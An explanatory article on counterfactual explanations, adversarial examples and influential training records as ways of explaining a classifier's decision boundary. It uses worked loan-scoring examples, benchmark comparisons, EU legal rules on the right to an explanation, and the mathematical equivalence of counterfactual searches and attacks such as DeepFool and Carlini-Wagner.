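# Counterfactual, adversarial and influential examples as explanations of a classifier's decision boundary

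## Classifiers, decision boundaries and explanation by example

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals, and a postal service's classifier sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. People affected by a decision often want a reason for it, and the rule itself is usually a poor explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights.

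Explanation by example shows a case instead of revealing the classifier's rule. The case may be a nearby input that would have received another decision (a counterfactual explanation), a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong (an adversarial example), or a past case without which the decision would have been different (an influential example). Wachter and colleagues illustrate counterfactual explanations with a refused loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. All three kinds of example give information about where the classifier switches from one class to another and why it switches there.

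### Scores, thresholds and the boundary

Most classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. For two classes, Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) give the general form as the sign of a scoring function, with one class for positive scores and the other for negative scores. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, lists the same default cut-off of 0, or 0.5 when the score is an estimated probability.

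The score and the threshold are separate choices. The scikit-learn example uses 1,000 German credit records, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad, and assumes that lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as turning away a good one. Tuning for these costs lowered the threshold on the estimated probability of "bad" from 0.5 to 0.03. This reduced the total cost on records kept out of training from 209 to 143 without changing the scores. So a change in the costs a lender assigns to its mistakes can turn an approval into a refusal, even if the applicant's circumstances and score stay the same.

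Suppose a bank decides whether to approve a loan using only the applicant's annual income, *a*, and savings, *b*, both in units of £10,000. It approves the loan if the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 25 is at least 0. One applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £20,000, so (*a*, *b*) = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 25 = −8, and the bank refuses the loan.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier changes from one class to another. Here it is the straight line 3*a* + 4*b* = 25, and points on the line count as approvals, because the rule asks for "at least 0". With three features the line would become a flat plane. A neural network generally produces a curved surface, and for digit images of 28 by 28 pixels that surface sits in a space of 784 dimensions, where nobody can draw it. This is a large part of the appeal of examples. Two inputs in different classes trap the boundary between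 them, since the class has to change somewhere along the line that joins them. (It may change more than once, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out, so a pair of examples can make the boundary look simpler than it is.)

A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The nearest boundary is usually where the top two scores tie, so *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between those two scores.

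### Loss and gradient

The numbers 3, 4 and −25 are the loan classifier's parameters, and training is the business of choosing them. Suppose the bank holds records of earlier borrowers, each with an income, a savings figure and a label: +1 if the borrower repaid, −1 if not. A loss function turns a score and a label into a penalty. One common choice, the hinge loss, is the larger of 0 and 1 − (label × score). A past borrower with a score of −8 who did in fact repay incurs a loss of 1 + 8 = 9. One with the same score who defaulted incurs none. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* records as small as possible:

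L(θ) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)]

where zᵢ is the *i*-th record, features and label together, and ℓ is the loss on it. In practice engineers often add a penalty on large weights. Every record enters the average, and that is why a training record can figure in an explanation at all: take one out, and the minimum may lie somewhere else.

The gradient of a function is the list of its rates of change, one for each quantity that can vary. The loan score's gradient is (3, 4) because another £10,000 of income adds 3 points and another £10,000 of savings adds 4. The gradient points in the direction in which the score increases fastest, and its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the increase per unit of movement in that direction. The loan score has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network's gradient varies from input to input and describes the function only near the input where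 it is computed. Training typically computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the parameters, adjusts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and repeats. Many methods that look for nearby inputs use the gradient with respect to the input and keep the parameters fixed.

The applicant's straight-line distance from the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6, because the score must rise by 8 points and the steepest route adds 5 points per unit. The nearest point on the boundary is (3.96, 3.28), which represents an income of £39,600 and savings of £32,800. Gemou and colleagues use the same method for classifiers in general, dividing the gap between the top two scores by the length of that gap's gradient. Where the scores curve, the result is only an approximation, and it becomes less reliable the further away the boundary is.

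### Measuring distance

The figure of 1.6 depends on measuring distance in a straight line. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a systematic review, found four distance measures in common use. They give the following distances for the refused applicant.

| Measure | Usual name | Smallest value that reaches approval | Where the applicant ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
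| Number of features changed | L0 | 1 | for instance (3, 4), savings alone |
| Sum of the changes | L1, or Manhattan distance | 2 | (3, 4) |
| Straight-line distance | L2, or Euclidean distance | 1.6 | (3.96, 3.28) |
| Largest single change | L∞ | 8/7, about 1.14 | about (4.14, 3.14) |

The applicant and the boundary are the same in every row, but the nearest approved point depends on the distance measure. Minimising the sum of the changes alters only savings, because a unit of savings moves the applicant furthest towards the boundary. Minimising the largest single change alters both features by the same amount. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, researchers have used the sum most, partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged and so gives explanations that people can understand. Minimising the number of changed features does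 this more directly, but that number changes in jumps, so a gradient-based search has no gradient to follow.

The right distance measure depends on what the distance represents. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, treat it as the effort of making the change in real life, and stress that choosing a measure may require domain knowledge. Software toolkits still often default to a p-norm, one of a family of formulas that includes the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance and the largest single change. Values of a categorical feature such as type of housing can't be subtracted, so a measure can only record whether the value changed. Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P²CE*, doubt that any single measure can suit everyone, since one person may find a moderate change in one feature easier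 than small changes in many. Their algorithm therefore returns a set of options in which no option beats another on every measure.

The units of the features matter as much as the distance formula. Income and savings share a unit in the loan example, so adding them is harmless, but the features in Wachter and colleagues' law-student example have different scales. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to come out exactly average, and measured squared straight-line distance on the raw numbers. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, the search returned an average of 8.4, although these averages normally stop at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Exam scores range far more widely than grades, so an absurd change in grades counted as a small distance. When they divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation,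 the result became 2.9 and 34.1. As a first choice, they recommend summing the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median).

### The data manifold

A scoring formula can score inputs that no real case could supply. The point (−5, 10) lies on the loan boundary, so the bank's rule would approve an applicant with an income of minus £50,000 and savings of £100,000. The region of input space where realistic inputs lie is called the data manifold, and none of the four distance measures accounts for it. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives a medical example in which the nearest input with a different outcome requires changing the patient's height by 3 metres.

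The problem is harder to spot in images, because the unrealistic part may be invisible. A barely visible change is often enough to put a picture in an entirely different class. Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that the altered picture lies slightly outside the "space of real-images". They conclude that, for an explanation, whether the alternative is possible matters at least as much as whether it is close. That seems right, but it is hard to check, since nobody has a formula for the set of realistic photographs.

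Researchers use indirect measures of whether a counterfactual is realistic. Oliveira and colleagues reject any candidate flagged by an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest after only a few splits. Gemou and colleagues measure the distance to the twentieth-nearest known example of the target class, and treat a short distance as a sign that the data support the change. Poché and colleagues avoid the need for such a measure by using only examples from the training data, which are realistic by definition. However, where the data are sparse, the nearest real example in another class may be far from the input being explained.

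Accuracy also does not determine where the boundary lies relative to the data. Gemou and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, built on different pretrained networks, whose accuracies differed by only 0.01. They ran the same search on both, with the same limits on distance and number of steps. The search changed the predicted class more often on one classifier than on the other, with a difference of 65 percentage points in success rate. Across their experiments, such differences depended on the support of nearby data as well as distance to the boundary.

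### Changing the input or changing the training data

A trained classifier's output on an input *x* depends on *x* and on the parameters θ, which in turn depend on the training data. Examples offered as explanations therefore differ in whether they vary the input or the training data.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples hold the model fixed and vary the input so that it crosses the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues describe the search for a counterfactual as nearly the same as training, except that training holds the data fixed and searches over the weights, while the counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and searches over the input. Influential examples hold the input fixed and vary the training data, which moves the boundary past the input.

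Both changes can get the refused applicant a loan. In the first, the applicant saves another £20,000 and moves from (3, 2) to (3, 4), which lies on the unchanged line. In the second, the applicant stays at (3, 2), but the bank deletes one old default from its records, trains again, and obtains the rule 3*a* + 4*b* − 16. The applicant now scores 1 and gets the loan, although one record among thousands would hardly ever shift the line that far. An applicant can act on the first kind of information, while the second is more useful to the bank, or to an auditor who suspects that some of the old records are wrong.

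The direct way to test a training record's influence is to retrain the classifier without it and compare the outputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the main drawback of this test is that it requires a new training run for every record tested. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

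Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are both made by changing an input. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that the same optimisation problem can produce either one, and distinguishes them chiefly by the true label. The classifier must misclassify an adversarial example, but not necessarily a counterfactual explanation. Partly for this reason, surveys disagree about which types count as example-based explanations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) includes counterfactual, adversarial and influential examples. Poché and colleagues leave adversarial examples out of their detailed review, arguing that they are synthetic and serve mainly to test robustness, but include prototypes, which are typical members of a class.

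Scoring features is a better-known alternative to all three. The gradient can provide these scores. LIME fits a simple linear model around the input and uses its coefficients as scores, while SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between this output and the average output. For the refused applicant, the gradient's scores are 3 for income and 4 for savings. These rank savings first but don't show whether £40,000 in savings would have been enough.

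## Counterfactual explanations: the nearest input with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation gives the refused applicant the bank's decision and a nearby set of facts on which the bank would have decided differently. Wachter and colleagues give it a fixed form: the classifier returned this score because certain variables had these values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, they add, the explanation changes the values as little as possible and so describes a "closest possible world".

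That phrase comes from philosophy. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true when, of all the possible worlds where I strike the match, it lights in the one most like ours. David Lewis, in the 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, kept the ranking of worlds by similarity but denied that there must be exactly one closest world. Several worlds may tie for closest, or there may be no closest world because another is always closer. Both cases occur in classifiers. If the bank gave income and savings equal weight and measured distance by the sum of the changes, every way of splitting the missing money between the two would be equally close. And if it approved only scores strictly above 0, no approved point would be the nearest, since another would always lie closer to the line.

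To explain a classifier's decision, Wachter and colleagues start with a different outcome and look for the closest input that produces it. This reverses the approach of Stalnaker and Lewis, who start with a change and ask what would follow. Wachter and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness, noting that philosophers have long debated the measure without agreeing on one.

The explanation also describes only the classifier. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust because the trust would vanish if the sign were different, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly show that a bank's classifier depends on something irrelevant to repayment.

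### The constrained form and the penalty form

Write *x* for the input to explain, *x′* for a candidate, *d* for the distance, *f* for the classifier and *y′* for the class the applicant wants. The constrained form of the search is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

A candidate that meets the condition has validity. Minimality concerns how near a valid candidate comes to the smallest change that would suffice.

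Gradient methods can't easily handle a condition that is either met or not, so Wachter and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Here *f* stands for the score and *y′* for a target score:

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The weight λ multiplies the gap between the score and its target. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) write it the same way in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers. Other papers multiply the distance by λ instead, so a large λ favours closeness over validity rather than the reverse.

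The penalty form doesn't guarantee a different outcome, as the loan example shows. With the squared straight-line distance and a target score of 0, the best candidate has a score of −8/(1 + 25λ), which is −0.31 for λ = 1 and −0.03 for λ = 10. The score never reaches 0, so the bank would refuse every one of these candidates. Wachter and colleagues increase λ and solve again until the result is close enough. Another remedy is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.5, any λ of at least 0.64 gives a valid answer. Either way, the program has to run the final candidate through the classifier before anyone shows it to the applicant.

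### What the applicant hears

Let *p* be the increase in income and *q* the increase in savings, in units of £10,000. The applicant's score is −8, so the loan requires 3*p* + 4*q* to be at least 8.

For straight-line distance, the shortest route follows the gradient, so *p* = 3*k* and *q* = 4*k* for some number *k*. Substituting gives 25*k* = 8, so *k* = 0.32 and the applicant ends up at (3.96, 3.28). The smallest sum of changes comes from raising savings alone by 8/4 = 2 units, which leads to (3, 4). Keeping the largest single change as small as possible means raising both features by the same amount *m*, so 7*m* = 8 and the applicant ends up at about (4.14, 3.14). The three distances are 8/5, 8/4 and 8/7, where 5 is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), 4 is the larger weight and 7 is the sum of the weights.

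The bank could tell the applicant to reach an income of £39,600 and savings of £32,800, to reach savings of £40,000 with the same income, or to reach an income of £41,429 and savings of £31,429. All three answers are correct for the same classifier, but the second makes savings look like the only problem. An applicant who heard only that answer would not know that a pay rise could also help.

The same thing happened to the law student with an average of 2.7. Wachter and colleagues' first search raised that average to an impossible 8.4. With their recommended distance, the average stays at 2.7 and the exam score rises from 18.3 to 34.9, so the explanation shrinks to one sentence about the exam. Whoever chooses the distance therefore helps determine the content of the explanation, and in practice that is usually the organisation that made the decision.

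### Four ways of searching

Gradient descent suits classifiers whose scores vary smoothly, such as neural networks. Suppose the search starts at the applicant's position, (3, 2), with λ = 1, a target of 0 and the squared straight-line distance. The gradient of the penalty there is 2 × (−8) × (3, 4) = (−48, −64), and the distance term adds nothing yet. A step of one hundredth of the gradient in the opposite direction leads to (3.48, 2.64), where the score is −4. After that, the distance term counteracts part of each step. The next step ends at about (3.71, 2.95), with a score of −2.08, and the search settles near (3.92, 3.23), just short of the boundary. The program then raises λ and continues.

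Descent on a curved surface can stop at a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but worse than some point further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random inputs and kept the best result. They used Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

Random search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps, and for an outsider who can submit applications but can't inspect the model. The program scatters candidates around the applicant, discards those that the classifier still rejects, and keeps the nearest of the rest. An evolutionary search then combines and alters the remaining candidates. Suppose two candidates succeed: (5, 3), at a straight-line distance of 2.24, and (3.5, 4), at 2.06.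 Their average, (4.25, 3.5), also succeeds and is only 1.95 away, so it replaces the farther one, and the process repeats. With many features, the search can require a very large number of queries, and it doesn't show how much closer the nearest successful input is.

Searching in a generative model's latent space helps keep the candidates realistic. A variational autoencoder, for instance, has an encoder that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an input. After training on real cases, the decoder tends to produce inputs that resemble them. The program encodes the applicant's data, then repeatedly changes the code slightly, decodes it, and runs the classifier on the result until the decision changes. One change to the code typically alters several features, roughly as they vary together in the data. However, the decoder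 rarely reproduces an input exactly, so some of the differences the applicant sees may be reconstruction errors with no bearing on the decision.

In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) train an autoencoder to output counterfactuals directly, so a new applicant needs no separate search. In their review, Verma and colleagues call this approach amortised inference, because each explanation takes little compute after one compute-intensive training run.

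The remaining method searches the training records for the nearest one that the classifier puts in the other class, whatever its recorded outcome. A past borrower at (4, 3) who repaid is not a counterfactual, because the bank's rule gives that borrower a score of −1. If the nearest approved record is (4, 4), the method gives the applicant a real case at a distance of 2.24, although an invented one could have been as near as 1.6. Showing a real record may also reveal another customer's finances.

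Verma and colleagues also mention exact solvers, which can guarantee finding the closest counterfactual for classifiers built from linear pieces, though the computation can become infeasible.

### Five qualities that conflict

Validity and minimality are the two qualities in the original definition, and later work added three more. Sparsity means changing few features, and plausibility means staying near the data manifold. Actionability means changing only what the person can change, which turns a counterfactual explanation into recourse. Verma and colleagues put all of them into one objective:

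minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X), with x′ in A

The term *g* penalises changes to many features, *l* penalises distance from the training data *X*, and *A* contains the inputs that the person could reach. Each addition can make the counterfactual further from the original input. Choosing (3, 4) instead of (3.96, 3.28) means the applicant doesn't have to change income, but it increases the straight-line distance from 1.6 to 2. Verma and colleagues also point out that a valid counterfactual guarantees a loan only if the bank is still using the same classifier when the applicant returns.

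Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, measured these trade-offs for 14 methods on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for regression. Earlier comparisons had used different data splits, models and measures, so a method could score better because of the set-up. Furman and colleagues gave every method the same data preparation and trained models, repeated each test on five splits of the data, and averaged the results over a simple linear classifier and a neural network. They measured validity as the success rate, sparsity as the share of features changed, and plausibility as the likelihood that a separate density model, trained on the data, assigned to each counterfactual.

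Their detailed classification results cover seven methods that explain one decision at a time. Most achieved perfect validity, so the methods differ mainly on other measures.

| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CADEX | Adapts a technique for making adversarial examples | Closest counterfactuals, but lower plausibility and only moderate validity on data that mix numbers and categories |
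| DiCE | Optimises a set of counterfactuals together | Fewest features changed, with lower plausibility |
| CCHVAE | Searches a variational autoencoder's latent space | High plausibility; fastest of the seven, at 11.7 seconds on average |
| PPCEF | Optimises with a density model of the data | High plausibility and second-closest counterfactuals |
| CEGP | Steers towards typical members of the target class | Few features changed; slowest, at 474.4 seconds |
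| SACE | Draws on past cases | Strongest adherence to the data manifold, but much more distant counterfactuals |
| Artelt | Optimises under a density constraint | Validity varied most |

No method was best at everything. Roughly as the loan example suggests, CADEX finds counterfactuals close to the input that tend to lie off the data manifold, while SACE finds more distant ones that stay near the data. Wachter and colleagues' original method took less than a second on some tasks, and its counterfactuals were also close to the input but could fall where data are sparse. On the regression datasets, it was about as accurate as CEARM, a newer method designed for regression, and took 7.4 seconds compared with CEARM's 69.5.

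There are two reasons for some caution about PPCEF's good results. PPCEF optimises plausibility under a normalising flow, a type of density model, and the benchmark also scored plausibility with a normalising flow. Two of the benchmark's developers, Furman and Zięba, also helped create PPCEF. These overlaps don't make the result wrong, but a different measure of plausibility might narrow PPCEF's lead.

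Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for one piece of advice for everybody. One of these, AReS, changed the decision for only 17% of people in a census dataset. This supports explaining decisions individually, at least where people's circumstances differ as much as they do in a census. The benchmark doesn't score actionability, so a method could do well on all four reported qualities and still recommend an impossible change, such as becoming younger. Its software does let users mark features as unchangeable.

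### A feature that nobody can change

Wachter and colleagues' law-school model had three inputs, including race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Their first search treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. For the two black students in their examples, this result changed their race to white. According to one of these explanations, the student's predicted grade would have been average if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

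This is useless and offensive as advice. Verma and colleagues would exclude race from the set *A*, which is clearly right for recourse. But the same sentence is evidence that the model treated these students differently because of their race, which someone contesting the decision would want to know. If the search excludes race, the model still depends on race, but the counterfactuals no longer show it.

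Which features may vary should therefore depend on the explanation's purpose. An auditor needs a search that can change race, while an applicant who wants a better result next time needs one that holds it fixed. Wachter and colleagues add that although a counterfactual that changes race shows that the model uses it, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Race never appeared in their explanations for the white students, even though the same model was using it.

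### A change that causes other changes

The original definition holds everything else constant, but in real life, changing one feature usually changes others. For example, a person gets older while earning a degree. If the classifier uses both education and age, an applicant cannot reach the counterfactual "same age, one more degree".

A causal counterfactual accounts for how changing one feature changes others. Suppose the applicant saves another £2,500 for every extra £10,000 of income. An ordinary counterfactual ignores this link, so it gives £56,667 as the income needed to get the loan through income alone. With the link, each extra £10,000 adds 3 points directly and 1 point through savings, so an income of £50,000 is enough, with savings rising to £25,000. The ordinary counterfactual overstates the income needed here. If a side effect lowered the score, it would understate the change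 needed, and an applicant who made that change would still be refused.

Markou and colleagues build such links into the search in two ways. Domain experts can write rules, for example that age never falls and that more education requires a higher age. For other links, an algorithm tests which features are statistically independent and infers a causal graph from the results. The training then penalises counterfactuals in which linked features fail to vary together or unlinked ones do. The rules are dependable for the links they cover. The inferred links are less dependable, because two features can vary together without either affecting the other, and the penalty is based on how they vary together rather than on what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

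Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and because checking the data for mistakes doesn't require them. If the bank recorded the wrong savings figure, correcting it changes nothing else about the applicant. This defence doesn't cover advice about what to do next, because actually changing one thing about the applicant can change other things too.

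### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would have left the decision as it was. The refused applicant might be told, "Even if your income had been £55,000, we would have refused the loan." The score would then be 16.5 + 8 − 25 = −0.5, so the statement is true. The applicant learns that a large pay rise alone won't be enough, which the nearest counterfactual doesn't show. A semifactual can also reassure someone the bank approved. An applicant at (6, 4) would have got the loan even with half the savings, since (6, 2) has a score of 1.

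A semifactual is invalid by the definition used for counterfactuals, because the output stays the same. It still shows how far an input can move in some direction without reaching the boundary. The search therefore looks for a distant point rather than a near one, but a useful semifactual has to move in a direction that might have been expected to help. Without that restriction, somebody with no income or savings would count as a better answer than somebody earning £55,000, because (0, 0) is further from the applicant's position than (5.5, 2) is. Telling applicants that they would also have been refused with no money doesn't explain why they were refused. If the boundary is curved, a refusal at £55,000 doesn't guarantee a refusal at £45,000.

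### What European law asks for

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that organisations could provide anyway. The EU's highest court has since ruled that the regulation does contain such a right.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told CK that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing, which left the refusal unexplained. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated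 process worked and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right.

The judgment then comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that this "could in particular be appropriate". The wording permits such an explanation but does not require one, and it does not specify the nearest change. People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the process used, and a counterfactual that mentions only savings would omit the rest. CK's experience suggests a more basic requirement, that the organisation compute the counterfactual on the model that made the decision.

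The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III, with some exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can therefore apply when a human decides with the help of a system's output, while the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't mention counterfactuals.

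The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general date of application, because the exceptions set out in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't include it. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in the sixteen months before then.

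## Adversarial examples and what separates them from counterfactual explanations

An adversarial example is close to a correctly classified input, but the classifier's prediction for it differs from its true label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that would make a network misclassify an image. The changes they found were too small to see. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, quote the original description of such a change as an "imperceptible non-random perturbation". Random noise of the same size seldom causes a misclassification, so the change has to be computed.

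A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every feature by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. In the loan example, the step raises income and savings by ε each and the score by 7ε. The applicant is approved once ε reaches 8/7, the figure found earlier for the largest single change. An image has thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

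Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, write the definition as three conditions, which they take from Freiesleben. Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *f* the classifier and *y* the true label:

d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

A program can check that the altered input is close to the original and that the output has changed, but whether the new output is wrong depends on facts outside the classifier. For example, the refused applicant's nearest approved point, (3.96, 3.28), is a counterfactual. It is also an adversarial example if a person with those finances would default, and we can't tell from the formula 3*a* + 4*b* − 25 whether they would.

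### One search for both

Freiesleben writes the problem behind both kinds of example as a single formula:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y′)

Here *d′* is any measure of the gap between the classifier's output and the wanted output *y′*. Wachter and colleagues use the squared gap in their penalty form. They acknowledged in 2017 that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". Methods for making adversarial examples are called attacks, and two well-known ones show how close the two literatures are.

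DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, looks for the shortest change δ that flips the sign of the score:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x)

Here *f* is the score, and ‖δ‖ is the straight-line length of the change. The program approximates the score as linear near the current input, takes the step −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² that would bring a linear score to 0, and repeats until the class changes.

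Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack of 2017 uses a penalty instead:

minimise c × ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

The features of *x′* must stay within a permitted range, such as the range of possible pixel values. Carlini and Wagner choose the function ℓ so that it is 0 or less exactly when the classifier assigns *x′* to the class the attacker wants. The constant *c* sets how much weight ℓ gets relative to keeping *x′* close to the original input.

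Leemann and colleagues compare three attacks with three counterfactual methods and conclude that all six solve the same problem. A reader could not tell from the implementation alone whether a method was meant to attack a classifier or explain it. Researchers have also begun to use attacks to produce explanations. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains the decisions of graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Earlier explanations mostly deleted links until the class changed. The new method also adds links, using an attack to find the additions with the greatest effect.

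### The two solutions coincide when the score is linear

For a linear score, a few lines of algebra show that the counterfactual search and DeepFool arrive at the same point. Let *w* be the list of weights, (3, 4) in the loan example, so that a change δ in the input raises the score by w·δ. Let *m* be the target score minus the present one, which for the refused applicant is 0 − (−8) = 8. With squared straight-line distance, and with λ now multiplying the distance, the counterfactual search becomes:

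minimise (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

At the minimum the gradient with respect to δ is zero:

2(w·δ − m)w + 2λδ = 0

Rearranging gives λδ = (m − w·δ)w, so δ must be some multiple *k* of *w*. Substituting δ = *kw* leaves λ*k* = *m* − *k*‖w‖², and therefore:

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

As λ shrinks towards 0, this tends to m w/‖w‖². When the target is 0, m equals −f(x) and the limit is DeepFool's step. DeepFool takes only one step here because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere.

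For the applicant, ‖w‖² is 25, so the limit is 8/25 × (3, 4) = (0.96, 1.28), which gives the same point as before, (3.96, 3.28). With λ = 25, the formula gives (0.48, 0.64), so the search stops half-way, at a score of −4, and the bank still refuses. The limit is needed because at λ = 0 the distance has no weight and every point on the boundary solves the problem equally well, whereas letting λ approach 0 singles out the nearest one.

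The Carlini-Wagner attack reaches the same point by a slightly different method. For two classes, its penalty ℓ is the larger of 0 and −2f(x′). With squared distance and no limit on the features' range, the solution is δ = *cw* when *c* is at most *m*/‖w‖², which is 0.32 here. With *c* = 0.2, the applicant's score is still −3. Any *c* above 0.32 gives the boundary point, because the penalty is zero there and moving further would only add distance.

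Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove both equivalences in the limit as λ goes to 0. The preprint (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) has a different condition, an "optimal" λ of ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which the published version drops. In the loan example, this λ is 25/24, which leaves the score at −0.32 and the applicant refused.

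The same paper pairs C-CHVAE, the latent-space method from Furman and colleagues' benchmark, with the natural adversarial example (NAE) attack. NAE searches for the nearest latent code whose decoded input changes the class. The two methods have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE is allowed to change every feature.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive upper limits on the distance between the solutions of a counterfactual method and an attack when λ is not 0, treating curved scores as locally linear. These limits are correct but can be very loose. In the loan example with λ = 1, the counterfactual and the DeepFool point are 0.06 apart, but the limit is 38.4. Reducing λ to 0.1 brings the points to within 0.006 of each other and raises the limit to about 398. The inequality allows for movement at right angles to *w*, but neither method moves the input in that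 direction. No measured distance exceeded its limit in their experiments, but that alone is weak evidence of how similar the methods are.

### Similarity on real records

Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison of the changes themselves is more informative. They used three datasets: census records of 48,842 people, labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year; COMPAS records of 10,000 criminal defendants, used to predict release on bail; and 1,000 German credit applications. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They then used each method to turn unfavourable outcomes into favourable ones. For every person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average correlation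 for logistic regression, then for the neural network.

| Pair of methods | Census | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Wachter and NAE | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.44, 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.57, 0.72 |

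Wachter and colleagues' method is much more like the two gradient-based attacks than like NAE, and C-CHVAE is more like NAE than like DeepFool. Knowing whether a method uses a generative model therefore helps predict its output more than knowing whether it was meant to explain or to attack.

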